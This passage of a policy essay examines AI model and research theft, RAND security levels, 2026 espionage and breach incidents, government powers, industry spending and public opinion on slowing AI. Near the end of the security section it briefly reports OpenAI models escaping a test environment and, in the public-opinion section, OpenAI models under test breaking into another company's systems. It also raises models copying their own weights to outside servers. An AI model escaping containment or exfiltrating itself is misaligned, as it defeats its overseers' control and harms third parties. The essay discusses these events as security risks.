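Theft would do the most damage during a slowdown. While American companies are moving at full speed, a stolen model soon falls behind. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, then a year after the theft the stolen model would handle tasks only about a tenth as long as the newest American model could. If the companies had halted, the stolen model would still match their best. In Gan's main example, a leader six months ahead can pause for about 12 months before the follower catches up. A theft on the first day of the pause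 would let the follower catch up immediately, although it would still have fewer chips with which to pull ahead.

### What a thief would gain

Stolen weights are useful immediately. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report for the research organization RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), points out that the thief can run and adapt the model without further research. Anthropic thinks a government could put a new hacking or targeting ability to military use within weeks.

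Running a stolen model still takes chips. One copy needs a tiny fraction of the chips that trained it, so a government could easily run enough copies to plan cyberattacks. Speeding up AI research takes far more chips, because many copies have to work in parallel and run large experiments. The five largest American owners have about 14 times as much compute as all Chinese companies together, so if both used the same share of it to run the same model, the Americans could run about 14 times as many copies. China could therefore steal the best model in the world and still do AI research more slowly than the United States.

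Stolen training methods are less useful at first than stolen weights but may stay useful longer, because a developer can apply them to every later model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that between 2012 and 2023 the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a thief who obtained a full year of improvements could do nearly three times as much with the same chips. In practice the gain would be smaller, because developers published many of those improvements and rivals find others independently. A method is also of little use to someone without the chips, data and engineers to apply it, though such a thief could sell it to a developer that had them.

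Employees may know things that aren't recorded in any file, and they can legally take that knowledge to a competitor. California does not enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a rival. A company can sue a former employee who uses its trade secrets, but it would struggle to prove that someone had skipped an experiment because they remembered it failing.

Weights are the easiest of the three to protect because they are large and sit on a limited number of servers. If a model's weights take up one terabyte and the company caps the data leaving those servers at 100 kilobytes a second, copying the weights out would take nearly four months, which gives the company time to notice. The cap would not protect a research method short enough to fit on one page. Experts at a RAND workshop said that even an idea as important as the transformer, the design behind most current language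 models, could leak in a conversation at a party.

### RAND's five security levels

The usual scale for AI security comes from an earlier RAND report, *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024). Each level of the scale describes the strongest attacker that a company could probably stop. The report also identifies 38 distinct ways to steal weights, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

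| Level | Attacker it should withstand | Attacker's approximate budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | $1 million |
| 4 | A routine operation by a leading intelligence service | $10 million |
| 5 | A top-priority operation by the most capable states | $1 billion |

In 2026 RAND added a similar scale for methods, based partly on the judgment of 20 experts. A company can be at different levels on the two scales. For example, it might protect its weights against a routine state operation but its methods only against opportunists. The experts thought attackers at every level could readily exploit people, including employees who say too much at a conference or a dinner.

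Companies don't publish their levels. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the nonprofit FAR.AI, guessed that most frontier developers were finishing level 2 and moving to level 3, with perhaps a few starting on level 4. That guess fits the public standard Anthropic adopted in May 2025, which was meant to stop most criminals but not sophisticated insiders or state attackers. Both sources may be out of date. If they are still roughly right, the companies are one or two levels short of what they would need against China.

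Nobody has shown that level 5 is achievable at a working AI company. A first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out what level 5 might require, and other groups are designing highly secure computing clusters. According to the newsletter post *Securing AI from exfiltration*, the companies' own security teams want better protection but are trying not to slow development. That is understandable, since a company that slowed its research to improve security would fall behind competitors that didn't.

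### The October 2026 incidents

On 9 October, police arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, on suspicion of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room at the company. OpenAI found the device about two days after it was installed, and its contents were encrypted, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Executives often used the room to discuss unpublished research, technical progress and dealings with the government. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its model weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room*.

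Alfozan pleaded not guilty on 6 November to the only charge, intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison (凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案*, 2026, a Chinese news report). On 24 November a judge granted him bail of $1 million, citing insufficient evidence that he was spying for the Saudi government (The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*). His lawyer said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors replied that the defense was wrong to presume the investigation was over (Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room*, 2026). The public evidence doesn't establish espionage, though the case may yet turn out to involve it.

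In late October, a security startup called Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in less than 12 hours, according to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026). The agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and internal messages, according to *agentes de IA de la startup Cathedral acceden a los sistemas internos* (Crónica Viva, 2026). Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had seen limited information from its IT, sales and personnel systems, but said its model weights, source code and customers' conversations with Claude were safe. It said it had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it and had blocked the access the same day. It also said it had no evidence that anyone else had used the same route, and that Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security.

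Neither incident involved a known theft of weights, which fits the view that weights are better protected than conversations. Research secrets can leak through meeting transcripts and internal messages, though Anthropic says these came from other parts of the business. In an earlier case closer to the core technology, a grand jury indicted a Google engineer in 2024 for allegedly taking AI trade secrets while secretly working for two Chinese companies, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft*. Somebody noticed each of these cases, but a capable intelligence service would try to leave no trace, so the lack of any known theft of frontier weights is weak evidence that none has happened.

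### Powers the government has and might acquire

American law protects AI secrets more by punishing theft than by requiring companies to guard against it. Under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, someone who steals a trade secret to benefit a foreign government can face up to 15 years in prison. The threat of prison is unlikely to deter an intelligence officer in Beijing, though it may deter an employee in San Francisco.

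| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Minimum security standards | Proposed at federal level |
| Reporting of security incidents | Mandatory in some cases, otherwise voluntary |
| Government vetting of staff | Required for classified work, proposed more widely |
| Help from intelligence agencies | Exists, and companies may decline it |
| Secure government-backed data centers for frontier training | Proposed |

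**Security standards.** *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, an early 2025 memo to the president from the think tank Special Competitive Studies Project, called for mandatory cybersecurity standards, rules for protecting weights and strict export controls on source code. Congress has not enacted such a mandate. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights but doesn't set a minimum level of protection. A federal rule could require level 3 now and level 4 by a fixed date. It would apply to every American developer, so none would lose ground to an American competitor by complying.

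**Incident reporting.** SB 53 requires developers to report a theft of weights only if it leads to death or injury, so theft by a foreign government might go unreported. Publicly traded companies must disclose cyber incidents that would matter to investors. The White House is building an early-warning channel that relies on companies' cooperation. Egan, Michaels and Withers (2025), in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, expect voluntary sharing to become less reliable as companies have more to lose from openness. They want officials to prepare a plan for mandatory sharing and testing in case voluntary sharing fails. They also want a review after every major incident. For a slowdown, the most useful rule would require developers to report any suspected theft of weights within hours. Otherwise, officials might keep a pause in place after a theft had erased the lead that justified it.

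Companies can check their employees' backgrounds, but only the government can grant a security clearance or search intelligence records for a person's foreign contacts. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication among the measures that security levels 4 and 5 are likely to need.

**Intelligence agencies.** After the OpenAI arrest, FBI director Kash Patel called protecting American AI one of the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities. The NSA already gives companies security advice. Agencies could also warn a company that a particular foreign service is targeting it, or test its defenses with the skills of a state attacker. The company would have to consent to such help and would often need staff with security clearances to receive it.

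**Secure data centers.** The Special Competitive Studies Project proposed building a large AI cluster on a military base near Washington, with a general in charge. The administration's AI Action Plan recommended standards for high-security data centers, mainly for military and intelligence work. The government hasn't required companies to train commercial frontier models in such data centers. These facilities take years to plan and build, so a government that waited until a slowdown began to start on them would probably have them too late.

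### What strong security would cost

The main way to protect methods is compartmentalization, meaning researchers learn only what their work requires. This limits how much one spy can take, but it also stops a researcher from learning that a colleague has already solved the same problem. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect levels 4 and 5 to reshape how a company works, and to reduce productivity more when the aim is to protect methods rather than weights.

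Gan's basic formula for a moving leader gives the fraction of its speed that the United States could sacrifice without shrinking its lead. It multiplies the share of the follower's progress that comes from diffusion by the share of diffusion that security blocks. If diffusion supplies 80% of Chinese progress and better security blocks a tenth of that diffusion, American research could run 8% slower with the same lead. If diffusion supplies only half, the figure is 5%. Most diffusion probably comes from public models and papers, which internal security can't block, so these allowances are more realistic than larger ones. They leave out the value of preventing a sudden theft of weights, which would justify a greater loss of speed. In a deliberate slowdown, losing speed would hardly be a drawback.

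#### Foreign researchers

The United States depends heavily on researchers from abroad. The Global AI Talent Tracker found that in 2022, 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions had earned their undergraduate degrees in China and 37% had earned them in the United States. The count is based on conference papers, so it may not match the staff of today's leading companies, but a ban on Chinese-born employees would still remove a lot of talent. The deemed-export rule does not apply to the many Chinese-born employees who are American citizens or permanent residents, and American law generally forbids employers to reject people because of their national origin.

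Excluding researchers can also send their knowledge to a rival country. In 1950 the government withdrew the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, because it suspected him of being a communist. He left for China in 1955 and later led its missile program. Vetting people individually would do less harm than excluding them by nationality, and it would also cover American employees who might sell secrets. But a clearance can take months, and some researchers would rather work elsewhere than report every trip and foreign friend to the government.

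#### Outside checking and military ties

Anyone who knows a secret might leak it, so strict security conflicts with embedded evaluators. Anthropic already redacts much of what METR sees. At level 5 a company might limit each evaluator to one project, which would hide the overall speed of research. Clearing a small group of evaluators to see everything would be safer than excluding them, though the public would learn less from their reports. If the research were classified, an employee who revealed a danger to the press could be committing a crime. Egan and colleagues recommend stronger legal protection for whistleblowers, which would need to include a safe way to take classified concerns to Congress.

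Security help would also bring companies closer to the armed forces. If a developer's models ran on a military base and its staff needed the government's approval to enter, the developer would find it much harder to refuse a military use than Anthropic did in February. The same arrangement would give officials direct control over training. They might use that control to speed up development, as the Special Competitive Studies Project intended when it proposed several projects modeled on the Manhattan Project.

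### How good security would have to be

A slowdown that relies on a lead needs security that holds for the whole slowdown. Suppose the government wants an 80% chance that nobody steals the best model during a 12-month slowdown. If only one company has a model that good, the chance of theft must stay below about 1.8% a month. If three companies have equally good models, each must keep it below about 0.6% a month, because a thief needs only one of them. Nobody can measure risks this small directly, but the example shows why the least secure company matters most.

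The best available evidence of security would come from long trials in which government teams, with the skills and budget of a foreign intelligence service, try to steal model weights and research secrets. The trials should cover every company with a frontier model and include attempts to recruit or place insiders. One failed attack would prove little, but repeated failures over a year, with the company detecting most attempts early, would be much better evidence. Officials would also want to know whether foreign intelligence services had obtained anything, which only American intelligence agencies are likely to find out.

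A leak would also be likely if Chinese models began to use several unpublished American methods soon after their invention, though a single match could be an independent discovery. The theft of weights is harder to detect this way, because a government might use a stolen model in secret and never release anything based on it.

The trials would have to include the companies' own models as attackers. A model that copied its weights to an outside server could end an American lead even if no foreign spy were involved, and OpenAI's models have escaped a test environment once.

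## Whether the government or the companies decide in practice

No law requires AI companies to go through security trials like these, so for now each company decides how well to protect itself, as it decides much else about AI development. Karpf thinks that competition for money sets the pace and that governments matter mainly through the incentives they create. We can roughly test that view against the main decisions of 2026, because we now know a good deal about who made them.

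| Decision in 2026 | Who made it | What it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Keep Mythos Preview from the public (April) | Anthropic | Public release |
| Stop more companies from getting Mythos Preview (by May) | White House | Release to partners |
| Postpone the order on reviewing models (May) | President Trump, after calls from opponents | Nothing |
| Require licenses for foreign users of two models (June) | Commerce Department | Release, for up to 18 days |
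| Adopt the White House Accord (September) | Trump and six companies | Nothing |
| Keep annual capital spending above $700 billion (October) | Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft | Nothing |

Officials made some of these decisions, about who could use a finished model or how the government would check one. The companies decided what to build and how much to spend on it.

### Mythos and the June order

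On 7 April, Anthropic announced its most capable model so far, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it would not release the model to the public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives the main reason as the model's hacking ability, which included finding and exploiting unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers without human help. No law required this decision and, according to a footnote in the card, neither did the company's own policy on dangerous models.

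Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software. They could use it only for cyber defense. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* promised up to $100 million in free use, after which participants would pay. The programmer Simon Willison accepted the case for giving defenders a head start (*Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*, 2026).

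The decision kept the model from the public but did much less to slow Anthropic's own work. Its staff had been using an early version since 24 February. The company had delayed their access by 24 hours while it checked that the model would not damage its internal systems, its first such check.

Anthropic could also afford to be careful. Its annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. A company struggling to raise money might have released the model. The head start was short, because by late May OpenAI had GPT-5.5, which was almost as capable.

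Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, cites press reports that the White House then stopped Anthropic from giving Mythos to more companies, on national security grounds. It did not examine OpenAI's plans for GPT-5.5 as closely. Kahn calls the intervention an "ad hoc licensing process" for one model. So Anthropic had chosen to restrict Mythos, but it could not freely loosen the restriction afterward.

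In June, Anthropic obeyed the Commerce Department's order on foreign users within hours and did not go to court. It was already fighting the Pentagon over the "supply chain risk" label, so it was willing to sue the government. But export orders are unusually hard to challenge, and Anthropic said it believed the order was a misunderstanding it could clear up. It also repeated its view that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair process set out in law, which would have made a lawsuit awkward.

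These episodes are evidence that the state has some power. Officials twice restricted a leading company's best models, and the company complied both times. They have not tried similar restrictions on training or on several companies at once.

### How the review order shrank

By May, officials from several agencies had spent weeks negotiating an executive order on advanced models. It would have let companies volunteer their models for government testing up to 90 days before release. Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May with technology executives present. He postponed the signing a few hours beforehand, while some of his guests were still on their way to Washington.

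Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, had spoken to Trump since the previous evening, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Sacks had attended briefings on the executive order that week and had reportedly said he would not oppose it. He then told Trump that voluntary testing would work like a licensing system in practice and slow releases. He also feared that a later administration could easily make it mandatory.

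Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the executive order and did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China. He also said that AI was doing "tremendous good" and bringing in large numbers of jobs (NTD's *Trump Postpones Executive Order on AI* (2026)). One of Axios's sources explained the postponement by saying that Trump "just hates regulation".

The industry was divided. OpenAI reportedly supported the order (SiliconANGLE, *Trump delays AI executive order after tech industry pushback*, 2026), and Kahn says Anthropic did too. Both were already limiting their best models to selected partners, so a review would probably have burdened them less than Meta or xAI. The administration was divided too. The Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies both wanted to run the tests. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, had suggested that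 the government approve models much as it approves drugs, and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, publicly rebuked him.

On 1 June, Trump met Sacks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. According to Shein's *Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking to Vet Powerful AI Models* (2026), Sacks accepted a version that cut the window from 90 days to 30. Trump signed it in private the next day. Sacks and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy, reportedly also influenced the clause saying the order does not authorize mandatory licensing (Washington Examiner, *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*, 2026).

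*Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) emphasized how much the order had shrunk, while *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) emphasized how far it went. Both descriptions are fair, because the order did less than the May draft but more than the administration had done before, when it mostly left AI companies alone.

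The 60 days mattered commercially. At the current rate, the time horizons METR measures grow by about a fifth in 30 days and by about three quarters in 90. A company that finished a model and then waited 90 days would be selling a noticeably outdated model. It could avoid much of the delay by submitting the model before it was finished, and it could continue its own research either way.

Zuckerberg had an even larger part in the White House Accord that Trump and six companies signed in September. The idea came from a conversation with Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, at a state dinner for Xi Jinping. Zuckerberg then discussed it with Jensen Huang of Nvidia and sent a draft to the other executives, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), which cites reports by Semafor and Politico. Huang and administration officials reportedly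 helped shape the text.

Zuckerberg and Huang had both played down fears of runaway AI that month, while Amodei, Altman and Musk were calling for more caution (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*). So the executives least worried about the danger had the most influence on the terms. Trump praised the industry's "self-policing" and promised to "never stifle" the technology's growth. In both May and September, executives who already agreed with the president got most of what they wanted. That shows they had access to him, but not that they could have changed his mind.

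### What the companies are spending

The largest technology companies report their capital spending every quarter, so these reports are a good place to look for signs of a slowdown. Most of the money now goes into data centers and their equipment. In October, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected to spend $720–740 billion in 2026 (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). That is nearly three times what they spent two years earlier (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*).

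| Company | Capital spending, July to September 2026 | October forecast for all of 2026 | Rise since the January forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $79 billion | $220 billion | $20 billion |
| Google | $51 billion | $195–205 billion | $20 billion |
| Microsoft | $45 billion | $170 billion | About $30 billion |
| Meta | $35 billion | $135–145 billion | $10–20 billion |
| All four | $210 billion | $720–740 billion | About $80–90 billion |

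Between the companies' July and October spending forecasts, several industry leaders called for pacing, among them Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory. Google's forecast did not change. Microsoft's fell by $5 billion, but only because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Companies order chips and buildings long in advance, so a decision in September to spend less might not appear in the accounts until 2027. But the companies have already said they will spend more next year, and Fitzgerald thinks the total will probably reach $1 trillion unless "pacing" prevents it.

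Investors have limited influence over the pace of AGI development. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost almost 13% of its market value in a day after its October results, and Amazon's shares fell by about 7%. Microsoft was also spending heavily, but its shares rose by about 4% because its cloud revenue had grown by 48% (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Investors seem to object to spending that brings in too little revenue, and they would have the same objection to a company that slowed down for safety.

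The companies could still run short of money. The four companies' combined free cash flow, which is what they have left after running costs and capital spending, was $62 billion in the year to September, down from $209 billion a year before. In the latest quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. If this continues, they will have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares. Spending has grown by an average of about 70% a year since 2024, but even $1 trillion in 2027 would be a rise of less than 40%. Lenders and shareholders could therefore slow the growth of compute before any official did.

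Companies that rent their compute have similar reasons to keep training. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the amount in 2025. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for data center capacity owned by xAI, a competitor. A developer that stopped training would normally still owe rent, and its rivals would readily take the chips. Amodei's plan for coordination is meant to solve this problem.

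### What the government stands to lose

The government has a large stake in this spending because it supports economic growth. In May, Epoch AI estimated that worldwide capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year, equal to about 3% of American GDP. A one-third drop in that spending would equal about 1% of American GDP. American output would fall by less than that, because some data centers are abroad and much of the money buys chips made in Taiwan. But builders, power companies and people with retirement savings in technology shares would still be affected. Google alone had $924 billion in future purchase commitments at the end of September, so many other businesses are counting on the expansion.

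The armed forces also use the companies' products. Segal points out in *The AI Balance of Power* that the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk while Claude was supporting American operations in Iran. The military was relying on a model it already had, so a delay to the next model would hurt it less than losing the current one, unless China closed the gap in the meantime. Trump cites the danger of China catching up more than any other, and he gave it as his reason for postponing the order in May.

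The government has little AI research of its own to rely on. Washington spent roughly $3.3 billion on nondefense AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while private American investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. The figures cover different periods and leave out military research, but the gap is too large for these differences to matter much. Segal argues that the laboratories therefore understand the technology better than their regulators do, and that a sudden advance could surprise the government.

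### Public opinion

The main pressure for restraint comes from accidents and voters. In July, OpenAI models under test broke into another company's systems, which strengthened the argument that companies were developing AI faster than they could control it. Most Americans already thought AI was moving too fast.

In February, 63% of respondents to Pew Research Center's survey said AI was advancing "too quickly", 19% "at about the right pace" and 2% "too slowly", while 16% chose "not sure" (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). An October poll by the Associated Press and NORC had a similar result, with 64% answering "too fast" and 27% "about right" (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). The questions differ, so the comparison is rough, but the July incident does not seem to have changed many minds.

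Most Democrats and Republicans think AI is advancing too quickly. In a YouGov (2026) poll that ended on 1 June, 71% of Democrats, 66% of Republicans and 59% of independents said so. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports an AP-NORC survey in which about eight in ten Americans wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a priority. Slightly less than half thought it was extremely or very important for the government to compete with China. Respondents weren't asked to choose between the two, but the results suggest that competing with China, Trump's main reason for going fast, matters less to the public than to him.

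Campaign groups have found even stronger support for regulation, partly because of what they ask. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns against dangerous AI, found that nearly three quarters of adults supported "slow, heavily regulated development" of advanced AI, though some people may want regulation without a slowdown. In May, the same group found that 87% of Republican voters wanted the government to have the power to block models that pose a national security threat. Few people would oppose that, because the question assumes that the model is dangerous. A more neutral poll, Gallup (2026), found that only 27% of Americans trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly. Most of the public therefore distrusts the companies that Trump relies on to police themselves.

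These opinions have had little effect on policy so far. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, but few people thought either party had an advantage on the issue. A politician who slowed AI down might therefore win few votes for it. Some of Trump's own supporters have put political pressure on him to act. In the week he postponed the order, more than 60 of them, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, signed an open letter asking him to test and approve powerful models before release.

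### Positions in Congress

Members of Congress disagree about AI more within their parties than between them. Among Republicans, Hawley wants government approval before release, Obernolte favors emergency powers, and Cruz and Thune prefer a narrow bill on biological and nuclear threats. Democrats are working with them on all three approaches, while Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, wants a pause.

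None of these proposals has become law. The Senate voted against blocking state AI laws and the House voted for the Remote Access Security Act, both by large majorities, but these votes were on narrower questions and neither would limit what an American company may train. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's November proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Bills that haven't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

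### Unwilling or unable

The government has not slowed AI. It may have enough power to do so and prefer not to use it, or it may depend on the companies so heavily that slowing them would do it too much harm.

Trump's statements support the view that the government is choosing not to slow AI. He has said repeatedly that he doesn't want to slow it, and nobody has reported a case in which he tried to and the companies stopped him. The restrictions on Mythos and the June order show that officials can act quickly against a company when they want to. Trump already disliked regulation when executives called him in May to ask him to avoid it.

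The argument that the government depends on the companies rests on the economic damage a real slowdown would do. Anthropic lost two products for less than three weeks in June, with little effect on the wider economy. But a limit on training at every leading company could reduce investment worth hundreds of billions of dollars and lower the value of millions of people's savings. Officials would also need the companies' help to write the limit and check compliance. Even a president with clear legal authority might back down if share prices fell for a week.

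On present evidence, choice explains the government's behavior better than inability does, because a president who doesn't want to slow AI has no need to find out whether he could. But that behavior is little evidence of what would happen if a president did want to slow it.

The government may be leaving AI training unrestricted by choice or because it depends on the companies, and a change of president could help show which. A new president who had promised to slow AI would inherit the same investment boom and the same military contracts. If that president limited training and the companies complied for a year, Trump's inaction would look like a choice. If the president granted exemptions as soon as markets fell, dependence would be the better explanation. A crash in AI investment would provide another test, because the government would have less growth to protect. If it still refused to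 limit training, economic dependence could not be the main reason.

The next president takes office in January 2029, which may be too late to matter if AI can replace human researchers in 2027, as Lifland and his colleagues expect. A serious accident could change Trump's mind before then, which would test whether the government or the companies decide. Suppose he ordered every leading developer to wait 90 days before using a new model for AI research. The companies report their results every three months, so he would have to keep the order in place while they gave investors bad news at least once.
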